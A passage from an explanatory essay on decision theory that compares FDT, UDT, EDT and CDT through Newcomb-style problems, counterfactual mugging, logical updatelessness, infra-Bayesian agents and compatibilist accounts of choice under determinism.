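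Demski's hypothetical differs from plain correlation, even though the fairy tale is a common cause of many people's choices. An agent who follows EDT and learns that she has taken one box becomes less sure that she ever read the tale. In Demski's hypothetical, she and the others have all read it but have drawn a different conclusion from it. This changes other people's reasoning and whatever results from that reasoning, but not the tale's other effects, such as any nightmares it gave its readers.

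The figure of 10% is harder to justify. Other Scots may take both boxes for reasons that share only some steps with the agent's, and nobody has a rule for scoring the overlap. If she estimates it from how often their choices match hers, she is relying on correlation again.

### Copies in the agent's own model

Demski also questions whether FDT needs an objective fact about copies. Bayesians treat the probabilities in a decision problem as the agent's own, and he suggests treating logical counterfactuals the same way. The agent's model would then determine what counts as a copy of her. This fits FDT's formula, which uses only her graph. She could follow FDT without answering Putnam's argument, just as people follow CDT without a settled theory of causation.

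Demski thinks such a model might be easy to learn. A robot that played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly against an exact copy of itself would see their moves match every time. Inferring that it controlled the copy might be easier than working out that the two were running on separate computers. But this inference uses only the correlation. If heat affected the robot's circuits so that its moves always matched the reading on a thermometer, it could infer just as easily that it controlled the temperature.

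Evidence also constrains probabilities in a way that it may not constrain these graphs. Someone who gives rain a 10% chance every day in a wet month will soon have a poor forecasting record, but two graphs that disagree only about an output that the agent's function doesn't produce make the same predictions about what she will observe. Demski grants that this extra freedom in choosing a graph is a drawback.

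### Explaining one event twice

Even if there is a fact about which function a system computes, the function may seem to add nothing to the physical explanation of the system's behavior, which is already complete. Philosophers of mind face a similar puzzle about how a thought can explain a movement that already has a sufficient physical cause.

Physical and mathematical explanations can both be good if they answer different questions. Suppose people keep trying to arrange 23 chairs in three equal rows. A physicist could in principle explain where every chair ended up in each attempt. The fact that 3 doesn't divide 23 explains why all the attempts failed, including those with other chairs in other rooms. In the same way, each calculator's circuits explain its own display, while arithmetic helps to explain why calculators with quite different circuits agree, even if numbers have no physical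 effect on the circuits.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* requires only that implementations of the same function "are considered (even counterfactually) to have identical results", so FDT does not depend on any particular account of what functions are.

However, an agent who follows FDT also needs to know what would happen if a mathematical fact were different. The fact that 3 doesn't divide 23 explains the failed attempts, but we can't infer from it what the room would look like if 3 did divide 23. Arithmetic also applies to much more than calculators. When MacAskill tries to imagine that 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336, he imagines radically different laws of nature, and perhaps a worthless world with no atoms. Yudkowsky and Soares want the agent to change the result in calculators and brains while leaving the rest of physics alone. Her graph can represent that change, but the role of mathematics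 in explaining physical events doesn't justify limiting the change in this way.

Demski at first replied that CDT must have the same problem, because physics is mathematics and so a different physical act would be a different mathematical fact. Another reader pointed out that physicists can describe a system with equations and calculate what would follow if its state suddenly changed. The calculation is well defined even though the change breaks a physical law. Demski then withdrew his argument.

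### The decision rule as a variable

MacDermott and colleagues offer a way to avoid some of these questions. In their mechanised causal graphs, each ordinary variable has a partner, called its mechanism, which sets how probable its values are given its direct causes. The mechanism for the agent's act is her decision rule, which specifies what she does for each observation. They represent FDT as choosing the rule r with the highest value of

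E(V | do(RULE = r))

In Newcomb's problem, changing the agent's decision rule changes the predictor's forecast. A decision rule in this sense describes only what the agent does, not which algorithm produces that behaviour or how anyone labels the algorithm's states. The dependence can be ordinary causation, since the predictor examined the agent before filling the box. MacDermott and colleagues note that a version of CDT that chooses rules without first taking observations into account also takes one box.

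Graphs of this kind can also handle MacAskill's crude predictor. If nationality influences both the agent's rule and the forecast, setting the rule by hand changes neither her nationality nor the forecast, so the agent takes both boxes. A predictor who learned a little about the rule itself would respond a little to a change in it, so there need not be a point at which the predictor suddenly becomes an implementation of the agent's function.

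To suppose that her rule was different, the agent has to suppose a different past, because the rule was in place before the predictor examined her. If determinism is true, the earlier past and the laws of nature entail what the rule was, so she has to imagine a different history or an earlier miracle. She would have to do the same if she followed Schwarz's suggestion and supposed that she was another kind of person.

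The method also doesn't settle the twins' case, since the agent cooperates only if the graph has a logical arrow from her rule to her twin's. According to MacDermott and colleagues, a causal model has to specify how to measure each variable and how to intervene on it. Anyone could in principle alter what the code compiles into on one machine, but nobody has specified how to intervene on the logical variable. Their paper defines six theories exactly, including FDT, and shows how they differ, but it doesn't prove that the logical arrow belongs in the graph.

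### Similarity as shared information

A theory could instead define similarity between agents exactly and let the agent learn about it like anything else. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) do this in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. They modify AIXI, the ideal agent that stands outside its world, so that each of its hypotheses describes a whole universe with the agent in it. The agent must then predict its own actions as well as its observations. They measure the similarity of two agents by mutual information, which is roughly how much one can learn about either agent's policy from the other's. An agent that knows it is playing against a copy treats its own cooperation as evidence that the copy will cooperate, so it cooperates without needing a graph of logical dependence.

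In the most general version, the agent initially gives more probability to universes with shorter descriptions. A description of a universe with two copies of an agent can contain the agent's program once and use it twice, so such universes get extra probability. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, with these starting beliefs, the agent's policy and its environment always have some mutual information.

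Measuring similarity by length of description also suggests an answer to Putnam. Getting from our calculator to the foreign one takes only a short instruction to reverse the sign. But to read the agent's algorithm into the economy, someone would have to list the economy's states one by one, and describing the two together would be no shorter than describing them separately. The exact lengths depend on the language of description, so some arbitrariness remains, but much less than if any mapping were allowed.

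Meulemans and colleagues also prove that their agents come close to an equilibrium in which each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how other agents' choices correlate with its own. The proof assumes that each agent's hypotheses include the true universe. To build agents that meet this condition, the researchers use a mathematical idealisation called a reflective oracle. Even in this equilibrium, the agents may be wrong about actions that none of them takes.

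Meulemans and colleagues openly side with EDT, so their framework doesn't supply the link that FDT was missing. Mutual information is symmetric, and it can be just as high when shared genes make two people act alike as when two machines compute the same function. Meulemans et al. count shared genes as one source of similarity. This is a sensible way to predict other agents, but FDT was supposed to identify which correlations the agent should ignore, and mutual information doesn't distinguish between them.

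### How a predictor could work

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, starts from the physical process instead and asks how anyone could predict people's choices in Newcomb's problem. He answers that a moderately accurate predictor needs only statistics, plenty of money and few scruples. She sorts people into categories by facts such as birthplace and whether they have studied philosophy. She then convinces a sample from each category that they are facing a real predictor, and records how many take one box.

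Suppose that 80% of people are in one category, where 5% take one box, and 20% are in another, where 55% do. If the predictor always predicts the majority choice in a person's category, she is right about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. She can make these figures equal by predicting one box for everyone in the second category and for a random 14% of the first. She is then right about 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers. An agent who follows EDT and applies this figure to her own choice values one-boxing at $770,000 and two-boxing at $231,000.

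The agent also knows things about herself that the predictor doesn't, and these may make her doubt that the predictor's overall accuracy applies to her. In one of Neal's models, the predictor is right 70% of the time, but a fifth of people belong to a group that the predictor can't detect. Someone who knows she is in this group should think the predictor only 56% likely to be right about her, which is still enough for EDT to recommend one box. Neal proves that the agent should keep using the overall accuracy if nothing in her beliefs distinguishes one category from another. He accepts that whether real people would meet such conditions is an empirical question.

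He thinks people facing this predictor should take both boxes, and defends this with a simpler game. The predictor makes the same forecast for everybody, and fills all the closed boxes if most people would take one box. Suppose the population is the adults of Toronto, and the agent knows that either 80% or 20% of them would take one box. If she thinks she is typical and initially considers the two figures equally likely, then given her own choice, it is 80% likely that the majority would choose as she does. EDT therefore recommends taking one box. Yet if anyone finds a million dollars, everyone does, and those who take both boxes always leave with $1,000 more than those who take one.

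An agent who follows FDT will usually agree. Her output could turn an 80% majority into a minority only if the choices of at least 30% of Torontonians changed with it. If she thinks that many people reason as she does, she has a reason to take one box, but she again needs a way to measure how similar their reasoning is to hers. Otherwise she should take both. This game weakens MacAskill's objection that the predictor's method shouldn't matter, because the usual claim that one-boxers end up richer is false here.

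Neal extends his conclusion to individual predictions. He argues that an agent who knew every causal link between her choice and the forecast would take both boxes, whatever the links were, so she should also take both when she doesn't know the links. Arif Ahmed had already rejected this kind of argument. He holds that the agent faces a different problem once she has this information, because her choice is no longer evidence about what the box contains. Neal's examples may persuade undecided readers, but they don't prove Ahmed wrong.

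Neal argues that nearly perfect prediction would require simulating the agent's thoughts, which is far beyond present technology. On a functionalist view, which holds that consciousness depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of, the simulation would be conscious and couldn't tell that it wasn't the real person. Anyone choosing between the boxes might therefore be the simulation, and if so, taking only one box causes the predictor to put the million in it.

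Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real person, and wants the real person to get as much money as possible. By CDT's standards, taking one box gains $1,000,000 if she is the simulation and costs $1,000 if she is the real person, an average gain of $499,500. CDT and FDT then recommend the same choice when the predictor uses a simulation, and CDT does so without supposing that a function has an output it doesn't have. But the argument works only if the predictor's machine really carries out the agent's thinking, and someone who accepts MacAskill's argument about the calculators will say that there is no fact about that either.

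## Choosing a policy before seeing the evidence

In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can imagine the closed box either full or empty because she hasn't looked inside. It is harder to see how she can imagine both once she has looked.

### Two transparent boxes

Gary Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. One holds $1,000. The predictor, who is right 99% of the time, put $1,000,000 in the other only if she predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind after seeing that both boxes were full. The agent sees that both are full.

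An agent who sees the million in the second box can have $1,001,000 by taking both boxes or $1,000,000 by taking only the second. She will take both if she follows CDT, and also if she follows EDT, because she already knows that the million is there and her choice can't be evidence against it. A good predictor can foresee this, so followers of either theory will nearly always find the second box empty. An agent who follows EDT would pay to be blindfolded before she sees the boxes, because she would then take only the second box and expect to find the million in it.

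FDT recommends taking one box, because the agent asks which output would be best for the input "both full". Let q be the probability that she takes both boxes if she finds the second one empty. In the model that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the two possible outputs have these values:

- With one-boxing, she gets the million if the predictor is right and finds an empty box otherwise, which is worth $990,000 + $10q.
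- With two-boxing, she finds an empty box if the predictor is right and gets $1,001,000 otherwise, which is worth $10,010 + $990q.

An agent who finds the second box empty has no reason to leave the $1,000, so q should be 1. One-boxing is then worth $990,010 and two-boxing $11,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with a case from Derek Parfit. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if she agrees to pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the agreement, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once the agent is safe, paying gains her nothing, so an agent following CDT or EDT would refuse. The driver can tell this and leaves her behind. Many people think the agent should pay the driver but should take both transparent boxes, although the payoffs have the same structure. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the framing misleads them. But someone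 might pay the driver out of gratitude, which they don't owe the predictor.

Transparent boxes make it harder to keep claim 3, that the past is the same in the hypothetical as it actually is. In the original problem, an agent who follows FDT already lets the prediction vary, but she doesn't know what it was. When the boxes are transparent, she has to imagine that a box is empty while she can see that it is full.

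Claim 2, that she needs a coherent situation in which she takes the option, is also in doubt. If the predictor is perfect, an agent whose policy is to take both boxes when she sees that both are full will never see them both full, so she never takes two full boxes. Schwarz objects that FDT sometimes has an agent judge an act by considering only scenarios in which she doesn't perform it.

A defender can answer that the thing being judged is a plan for responding, not a single act. A country can sensibly judge a plan to fight back if attacked by how rarely anyone would attack it. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the agent shouldn't assume her current reasoning is controlling her body, since the predictor has reasoned through the same steps. If the reasoning leads to two-boxing, it has probably occurred only in the predictor's model. In UDT, the agent chooses the whole plan.

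### Dai's proposal

In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Dai treats the agent as a program, S, that receives an input X containing all its memories and observations and returns an output. The universe is a larger program that runs S inside it. To compare two outputs, S works out how the larger program would run if S returned each of them on X. In each case, any program logically equivalent to S, such as a predictor's model of it, would return the same output. S may be unsure which program the universe is, so it considers many and picks the output with the highest expected utility.

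An ordinary Bayesian first discards the possibilities that her observations rule out. S skips this step and makes every calculation from the same starting beliefs. It uses the input only to identify the case for which it is choosing an output.

S still uses evidence. Suppose an urn contains five red balls and five white ones, and someone draws them out one by one. Before each draw, S gives a probability that the next ball is red, and it scores more for accurate forecasts. S gets the best average score over all possible orders by dividing the number of red balls left by the total number left. After one red ball is drawn, S answers 4/9, as a Bayesian would. The two approaches give different answers when what happens in one possibility depends on what the agent would do in another.

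Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging, which *Timeline of decision theory* dates to March 2009, is the standard example. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, he gives her $10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid on heads. The coin has landed heads, and he is asking for the $100.

| | Heads | Tails | Average |
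|---|---|---|---|
| She would pay | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
| She would refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Being someone who would pay has an expected value of $4,950 before the toss if the predictor makes no mistakes, but after heads, paying is a certain loss of $100. An agent who follows UDT pays anyway. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) argues that her decision affects both the heads universe and the tails universe, that the two have equal weight, and that finding out which one she is in doesn't change that.

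Under CDT and EDT, she refuses once she has seen the coin, though she would gladly have committed herself earlier. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page on LessWrong, the forum where Dai published his proposal, explains when each theory stops recommending the commitment. A follower of CDT would commit herself only before the predictor examined her, because only then would the commitment cause his prediction. A follower of EDT would commit herself at any time until she saw the coin.

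Neal's point about simulations in Newcomb's problem gives her a reason to pay even if she updates in the ordinary way. If the predictor runs a conscious simulation of her whenever the coin lands tails, and she thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real person, then paying gains the real person $4,950 on average, as before.

That argument needs a simulation, but the problem can arise without one. Demski and Garrabrant describe a game in which Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability, p, that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. In this round her card is low, so she would lose nothing by showing it. But Bob knows how she thinks. If she would show a low card, he can infer that a hidden card is high, so she would lose $1 whenever she drew a high card and 50 cents on average. If she never shows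 her card, Bob says 50% and she loses 25 cents every time. She therefore does better on average by never showing her card, even though hiding it in this round costs her 25 cents.

### From outputs to policies

In 2010, Dai corrected a flaw in his first version. In LessWrong's example, someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and lets her choose $10 or $20. This person also simulates what she would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and gives her nothing if the two choices differ.

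In the first version of UDT, she chooses an output for heads and predicts her output for tails. Let r be the probability that she would take the $20 on tails. Taking the $20 on heads is worth $20r, and taking the $10 is worth $10(1 − r), so she takes the $10 if r is below one third. She may make the same calculation on tails, so an agent who expects to take the smaller sum takes it, much like the EDT agent who takes $1 because she is certain that she will.

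The corrected version has her compare whole policies. Taking the $20 on both sides is worth $20, taking the $10 on both is worth $10, and the mixed policies are worth nothing. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the rule as

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

where f is a policy, E runs over the possible histories of the world, U(E) is the utility of a history, and M(f, E) is the probability of that history if the agent carries out f. She finds the best policy, f*, before she considers any input, and on receiving X she does f*(X).

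Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer a version of FDT that chooses policies. They set it aside in their paper because, as far as they can tell, it makes a difference only in problems with several agents.

This lets UDT handle the case of the agent looking at a full box more cleanly than FDT does. She judges her policy from a starting point at which she hasn't seen the box and it could be full or empty, so she doesn't have to suppose that the full box she sees is empty. Claim 3 no longer holds for what she has observed, but nothing in her hypothetical contradicts the beliefs she is using.

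### Burning to save $100

Sticking to a policy can do an agent much more harm than losing $100. In Bomb, a case from MacAskill's critique of FDT, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent, predicted that she would take Right, and therefore put the bomb in Left. If the prediction had been Left, there would be no bomb. The predictor makes a mistake only once in a trillion trillion cases, and left a note explaining all this. The agent is the last person in the universe, so her choice can't affect her reputation or any later prediction.

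FDT and UDT recommend Left. A policy of taking Left kills her once in 10²⁴ cases, while a policy of taking Right costs her $100 almost every time. Taking Left is therefore the better policy unless dying is worse for her than losing 10²⁶ dollars.

MacAskill thinks taking Left here is plainly irrational. The agent knows exactly what each box will bring, and he holds that someone who knows this should take the outcome she prefers. The usual reply is that his example shows the policy of taking Left at its worst. Of a trillion trillion agents with that policy, all but about one find no bomb and save $100, so it seems unfair to judge the policy by the exception.

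The reply is right about the policy, but the oddity remains. Someone who loses a good bet can't get out of it, whereas the agent in Bomb can still take Right.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept a similar result in a less dramatic case. A blackmailer demands $1,000 to withhold information whose release would cost the agent $1,000,000. She makes the threat only if she predicts that the agent will pay, but she wrongly predicts that 0.09% of those who would refuse will pay. A policy of refusing therefore costs $900 on average, which is less than the $1,000 demanded, so under FDT the agent refuses even after receiving the blackmail letter and knowing that the blackmailer has made a mistake. At an error rate of 0.11%, refusing would cost $1,100 on average, so the agent would pay.

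Schwarz points out that among people already facing blackmail, those who follow CDT do far better than those who follow FDT and refuse to give in. Followers of FDT do better only if we also count the threats they never receive. Schwarz agrees that an engineer designing an agent should count those threats, but she could still build one that follows CDT and make it too proud to give in, or make it care what happens to its twin. These desires would lead the agent to resist blackmail and cooperate with its twin, though it would still take both transparent boxes.

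*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* offers a way to keep the updateless verdicts by attributing them to something like "cooperating with your past self" rather than to decision theory. This makes it easier to understand why someone might pay the driver in the desert. In Bomb, though, the agent's past self may never have thought about boxes or bombs, in which case the agent would be burning to death to keep a commitment she never made and would have made only if asked.

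### A starting point nobody chose

UDT makes the right choice depend on beliefs that the agent may no longer hold. Suppose her starting beliefs gave tails a probability of t. A policy of paying in the counterfactual mugging is then worth

$10,000t − $100(1 − t)

which is positive if t is above about 1%. Take two agents who have both seen the coin land heads and now agree about everything. If one began with t at 50% and the other with t at 0.5%, the first should pay and the second should refuse. Ordinary Bayesians who start with different beliefs usually come to agree as they see more evidence. Here no amount of looking at the coin will help, because neither agent uses what she sees to discard the other side.

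She didn't choose these starting beliefs. If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature entail both those beliefs and how she calculates, so which policy she will find best is settled before she begins. If under that policy she keeps her hand down, she can work out the value of raising it only by considering a policy she was never going to adopt. The four claims therefore conflict over the policy in the same way they conflicted over the hand.

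This is part of M(f, E), the probability of a history if she carries out f, so the formula doesn't show it. Dai leaves it to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that somehow forms beliefs about the consequences of each output, and he calls how to handle mathematical uncertainty an open problem. According to LessWrong, Soares has said that Dai doesn't want to use FDT's graphs and hopes to condition on the output while the agent is still uncertain about it. If so, UDT needs the same account of logical uncertainty that the evidential version of FDT lacks.

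A comment under Dai's post takes the creator's view as the starting point, so the agent should do what its creator would want. The agent imagines that its creator had time to write a table with the best output for every possible input, and looks up the entry for the input it has received. Another reader replied that this could be called "pass the buck" decision theory. The joke is fair because the creator's beliefs have a history too, and she would face the same difficulty in comparing the tables she didn't write.

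People don't have such a table, and it isn't obvious which of a person's earlier selves should count, since a newborn, for example, has no beliefs about fair coins. Demski and Garrabrant point out that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. This can be true in a Bayesian model, where the starting beliefs can include every possibility. But a physical agent is smaller than her world and sometimes thinks of new possibilities, so her earlier self doesn't know enough to make all her decisions.

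### How much mathematics to forget

Suppose the predictor uses a distant digit of π in place of the coin. He asks the agent for $100 if the digit is even, and he pays her $10,000 if it is odd and he predicted that she would pay if it were even. He shows her a calculation proving that the digit is even. Before she saw it, she thought odd and even equally likely, so a policy of paying looked worth $4,950 to her. But unlike the coin, which could have landed tails, the digit could never have been odd.

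Whether she should pay depends on how much mathematics her starting beliefs contain. If they contain all of it, she refuses. But then they also contain the result of her own calculation, which brings back EDT's trouble with options of probability zero. So she has to start out ignorant of some mathematics to choose at all.

Too much ignorance is just as bad. If she sets aside everything she knows about arithmetic, she can't work out what any policy would lead to. The predictor could also bet on whether 4 × 4 is even, and it would be strange for her to give him $100 because she once hadn't learned to multiply. The right starting point is presumably somewhere in between, but nobody has found a principle for identifying it. Demski and Garrabrant list this problem, which they call logical updatelessness, among the main open problems in decision theory. UDT fits naturally with Bayesian beliefs,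 but such beliefs leave no room for logical uncertainty.

Logical inductors, systems whose probabilities improve day by day, illustrate the trade-off. An agent could choose her policy using the probabilities from an early day, before the inductor has worked out the digit. Using an earlier day lets her accept more bets of this kind but makes her judgement about everything else worse.

Other agents make the problem worse. In an example from LessWrong, Alice threatens to hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her, even though doing so would harm her more than the theft. Under UDT, she should carry out the threat if people seldom steal from someone like her, because she will rarely have to act on it. But Bob might adopt a policy of stealing whatever anyone threatens, in the hope that Alice will foresee this and give up. Each gains by choosing a policy without considering the other's.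 If both do so, Bob steals, Alice attacks him, and both are worse off.

By 2023 Dai himself had doubts about UDT. He wrote that it had shown decision theory to be more puzzling than people had realised, and that he wasn't sure it was even on the right track. His list of unsolved problems included logical updatelessness and the race to make commitments first.

### Infra-Bayesian agents

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and others have developed since 2020, is an attempt to make policy choice work for an agent who can't describe her whole world. Where she has no basis for a probability, she keeps a set of possible models without weighting them, and chooses the policy whose worst result across those models is best.

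She also updates in an unusual way. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, represent each model by a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and an extra amount b. The value of a policy with return f is

λ · E_μ[f] + b

When an observation rules out an outcome, the agent removes it from μ but adds its expected value to b. Aryal and colleagues don't discuss the counterfactual mugging, but the rule would apply to it. After heads, an ordinary Bayesian considers only the $100 loss. The infra-Bayesian agent keeps half of that loss, −$50, and adds to b the $5,000 expected from tails under a policy of paying. Paying is still worth $4,950 before a final rescaling, so the agent can learn from the coin and still make the choice it would have made beforehand.

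Aryal and colleagues built a simple agent of this kind and tested it on a small version of Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the other. The agent takes one box with probability p, and the predictor reads p and has accuracy α. The expected reward is

10[p(2α − 1) + 1 − α] + (1 − p)

which rises with p if α is above 0.55. In the tests, the agent took one box above that level and both boxes below it.

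The researchers conclude that the agent took one box for the correct reason. But they had given it the full table of payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, including how the prediction depended on its policy, so it didn't have to learn any of this. The experiment shows that an agent can use this information well, but not how an agent could discover it, which is also the main gap in FDT.

Another of their experiments tests how much starting beliefs matter. The agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. In safe worlds, one machine gives rewards more often than the other. In risky worlds, that machine also occasionally takes 1,000 points from the agent. When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that began 99% sure that its world was safe suffered this loss in 65% of runs. The infra-Bayesian agent, which did not assign probabilities to its world being safe or risky, suffered it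 in 4%, as did a Bayesian agent with accurate starting beliefs. But when only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution typically left it about 40 points short of the best policy, compared with less than half a point for the Bayesian agent with accurate beliefs.

The infra-Bayesian agent therefore depends less on exact starting probabilities, but someone still has to decide which possibilities it should guard against. Its designers also gave it a list of policies and a model of what would happen under each. In that respect it is more like Alexei, who plays his game from outside, than Emmy, who has to work out for herself what each policy would lead to.

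## What it means for a determined agent to control its choice

Whether an agent compares acts, outputs or policies, she reasons as if it were up to her which one comes about. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this to seem odder in FDT than in CDT. An agent who follows FDT acts as though she controlled a mathematical function and even, when she can see into the boxes in Newcomb's problem, events in her own past. A critic might say that FDT does well only on problems that reward this delusion. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that she is no more deluded than someone who follows CDT in a deterministic world.

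### One possible act and one possible output

Their argument has three premises:

1. A deterministic agent can really take only one act.
2. A function can have only one output for a given input.
3. An agent who follows CDT chooses by imagining worlds in which her act varies, and an agent who follows FDT chooses by imagining worlds in which the output of her function varies.

They conclude that any principled objection to saying that an agent controls the output also applies to saying that a determined agent controls her act. If they are right, worries about control give no reason to prefer either theory.

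This is a good answer to a causal theorist who accepts determinism and objects to FDT only because f(x) has a single possible value. But a causal theorist can also make the principled objection that an agent controls only what her deliberation causes. Her deliberation causes her hand to stay down, even if determinism is true, but it doesn't cause any fact of mathematics. Yudkowsky and Soares think causation is too narrow a test. They may be right, but the argument from single values doesn't show that.

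"Only one" also has a different meaning in each of the first two premises. Keeping her hand down is the only act compatible with the actual past and laws, and she might have raised it if either had been different, whereas f(x) would have the same value under any past and any laws. A critic may reasonably hold that violating logic is more serious than violating a law of nature. When Lewis imagines the raised hand, he adds a small miracle to an otherwise orderly world and can use ordinary logic to work out the rest, but an agent who imagines a different output for f(x) can't rely on ordinary logic in this way.

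Yudkowsky and Soares answer that "both hypotheticals contain impossibilities". An agent who follows CDT imagines fooling a predictor who is never wrong, and an agent who follows FDT imagines an empty box where she sees a full one. In their view, the only difference is that followers of FDT get richer. That may be their best argument, but it appeals to results and no longer to the claim that the two hypotheticals are equally impossible.

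Even a complete success would show only that FDT is no worse off than CDT. If a determined agent can't control anything, both theories are equally mistaken, so both need an account of how she can.

### "Could" as part of a search

Compatibilists hold that an agent can choose freely even if her choice is determined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* notes that many philosophers now use "compatibilism" for a claim about moral responsibility, but decision theory doesn't need to settle whether anyone deserves praise or blame.

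Yudkowsky gives a compatibilist account of the word "could" in *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008). He describes a simple planning program with a starting state, a goal and a list of actions. The program labels a state "reachable" when it has a way to get there. If it can get from San Jose to San Francisco, and from San Francisco to Berkeley, Berkeley gets the label too. The program's own actions get the label without any search, because the search has to begin somewhere. Likewise, if a person can throw a rock, and the rock would break a window, she can break the window.

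Yudkowsky thinks "I could do it" is what this labelling feels like from the inside. People mistake the label for a feature of the world. When they hear that determinism is true, they think all their actions but one should be labelled "impossible", which contradicts their sense of having options.

On Yudkowsky's account, "she could raise her hand" means roughly that she would raise it if she wanted to. This can be true even if it is physically impossible that she will raise it, since it may be physically impossible for her to want to. In this sense, a man with no wish to die could jump off a cliff, although nothing in his brain will ever lead him to choose to. Yudkowsky distinguishes this from the "could" in "I could have a heart attack at any time", which means that a heart attack has some probability, not that the speaker can have one whenever she likes.

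The program can't go straight to the only action it can output, because it determines which action that is by comparing all the actions. Similarly, John McCarthy's *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2002) describes a deterministic mechanism that makes its choices by using a non-deterministic theory as a computing device.

*Initial Thoughts on Dissolving "Couldness"* instead equates "could" with the fact that nobody, including the agent, can know what a decision algorithm will choose without running it. But the theorems behind this claim only rule out a method that predicts every algorithm's choice without running it, so someone may still be able to predict a particular algorithm's choice. Someone can be sure that a friend will take $10 over $5, and it still seems true that the friend could have taken the $5.

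Yudkowsky's account explains why rejected options feel open, so it largely meets the standard he set in *Dissolving the Question*. It helps less with evaluating those options, because the search relies on conditionals of the form "if the output were A, state X would follow". A programmer can supply these for a simple planner, but they are what EDT, CDT and FDT disagree about.

Yudkowsky points out that a good planner saves effort by discarding whatever it can prove to be physically impossible, such as a perpetual motion machine. But if determinism is true, all but one of the planner's own actions are physically impossible too. The planner must therefore keep considering those actions, much as Nesov's rule protected the options of agents that reason by proof.

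### Choice machines

Gary Drescher presents a similar view in *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, a 2009 talk. He imagines a virtual world whose program determines everything that happens in it. An agent in this world can move right and get some fruit, or move left and fall off a cliff. It works out what would happen if it moved each way, and it moves right because it prefers the fruit. Drescher calls this process choice. He thinks the agent still chooses even though the program already settled the result, just as a computer still adds a list of numbers even though the numbers already settle the total.

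The agent imagines a fall that never happens, and imagining it helps prevent it. An agent that stopped comparing its options because it couldn't change the future would be more likely to go over the cliff.

Drescher then applies this to the past. If determinism is true, there are possible states of the universe that would lead, by the laws and a billion years later, to his right hand being up. If he wants the universe to have been in such a state a billion years ago, he only has to raise his hand now. He doesn't cause the past state or change it. But he can't change what his hand will do either, and he concludes that he has exactly as much choice about the past state as about what his hand will do.

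This is an early form of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, and it leaves the same gap. The movement of Drescher's hand and the past state are equally unalterable, but he causes only the movement. Drescher accepts this and denies that choice requires causation. To defend this denial, he needs a theory of what would be true if he acted differently. He says the talk doesn't contain one, and describes the theory in his book *Good and Real* as arguably a modified form of evidentialism.

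Joe Carlsmith argues for a similar conclusion in his 2021 essay *Can You Control the Past?*, using a deterministic agent and an exact copy far away. The copy does whatever the agent does, though no signal passes between them. Carlsmith thinks there is a real sense in which the agent decides what the copy does, even if the copy acted long ago. The case is persuasive because the agent could try any act it liked and would never find a mismatch. But the robot whose moves always matched a thermometer would never find a mismatch either, so control must take more than a perfect match.

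### What Lewis thought we can do

David Lewis was a compatibilist who accepted that if a determined agent had acted differently, a law of nature would have been false. He had to explain why this doesn't give her the power to break laws. In his 1981 paper *Are We Free to Break the Laws?*, he distinguished two kinds of ability:

- In the weak sense, an agent can make a proposition false if she is able to do something such that, if she did it, the proposition would be false.
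- In the strong sense, her act, or something it caused, would itself have to make the proposition false.

A woman who keeps her hand down can make a law false in the weak sense. If she had raised her hand, a small miracle would have happened just beforehand, but raising her hand wouldn't have caused the miracle. To make a law false in the strong sense, she would have to do something like throw a stone faster than light. *Lewis on what we can do* (Pruss 2010) explains that Lewis rejects the principle that if I can do A, and B would be true if I did, then I can make B happen.

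An agent can also have an ability without having a reason to use it. Sandgren and Williamson accept that a woman is able to take a bet that the past and the laws of nature determine her to refuse, but they call taking it wishful.

In *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, Helen Beebee defends Lewis's claim that acting freely in a deterministic world does not require the ability to perform miracles. However, she thinks that, given his own view of laws, Lewis cannot rule out that we have this ability. To repair the problem, she proposes a broadly conditional account of abilities, the same general approach as Yudkowsky's "if I wanted".

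Lewis's weak sense of ability doesn't help an FDT theorist who wants to say that the agent is able to raise her hand and that, if she did, f(x) would be "raise it". This conditional is false on the standard theory of counterfactuals. Raising her hand is possible, so the theory considers the closest possible worlds in which she does it. Lewis's distinction allows for different laws of nature, but mathematics is the same in every possible world. In those closest worlds, then, f(x) is still "keep it down", and the agent's brain has slipped or has computed some other function.

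### The consequence argument

Lewis was replying to Peter van Inwagen, who argued that nobody has a choice about anything if determinism is true. The informal idea, according to Uzquiano's *The Consequence Argument*, is that we have no control over the laws or over the world before we were born, and therefore no control over anything they entail.

Gustafsson (2017), in *A Strengthening of the Consequence Argument for Incompatibilism*, sets out van Inwagen's formal version from 1983. Let Np mean that p is true and that no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether p. Let □p mean that p is necessary, and let p ⊃ q be the material conditional. There are two rules:

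- Alpha: from □p, infer Np.
- Beta: from N(p ⊃ q) and Np, infer Nq.

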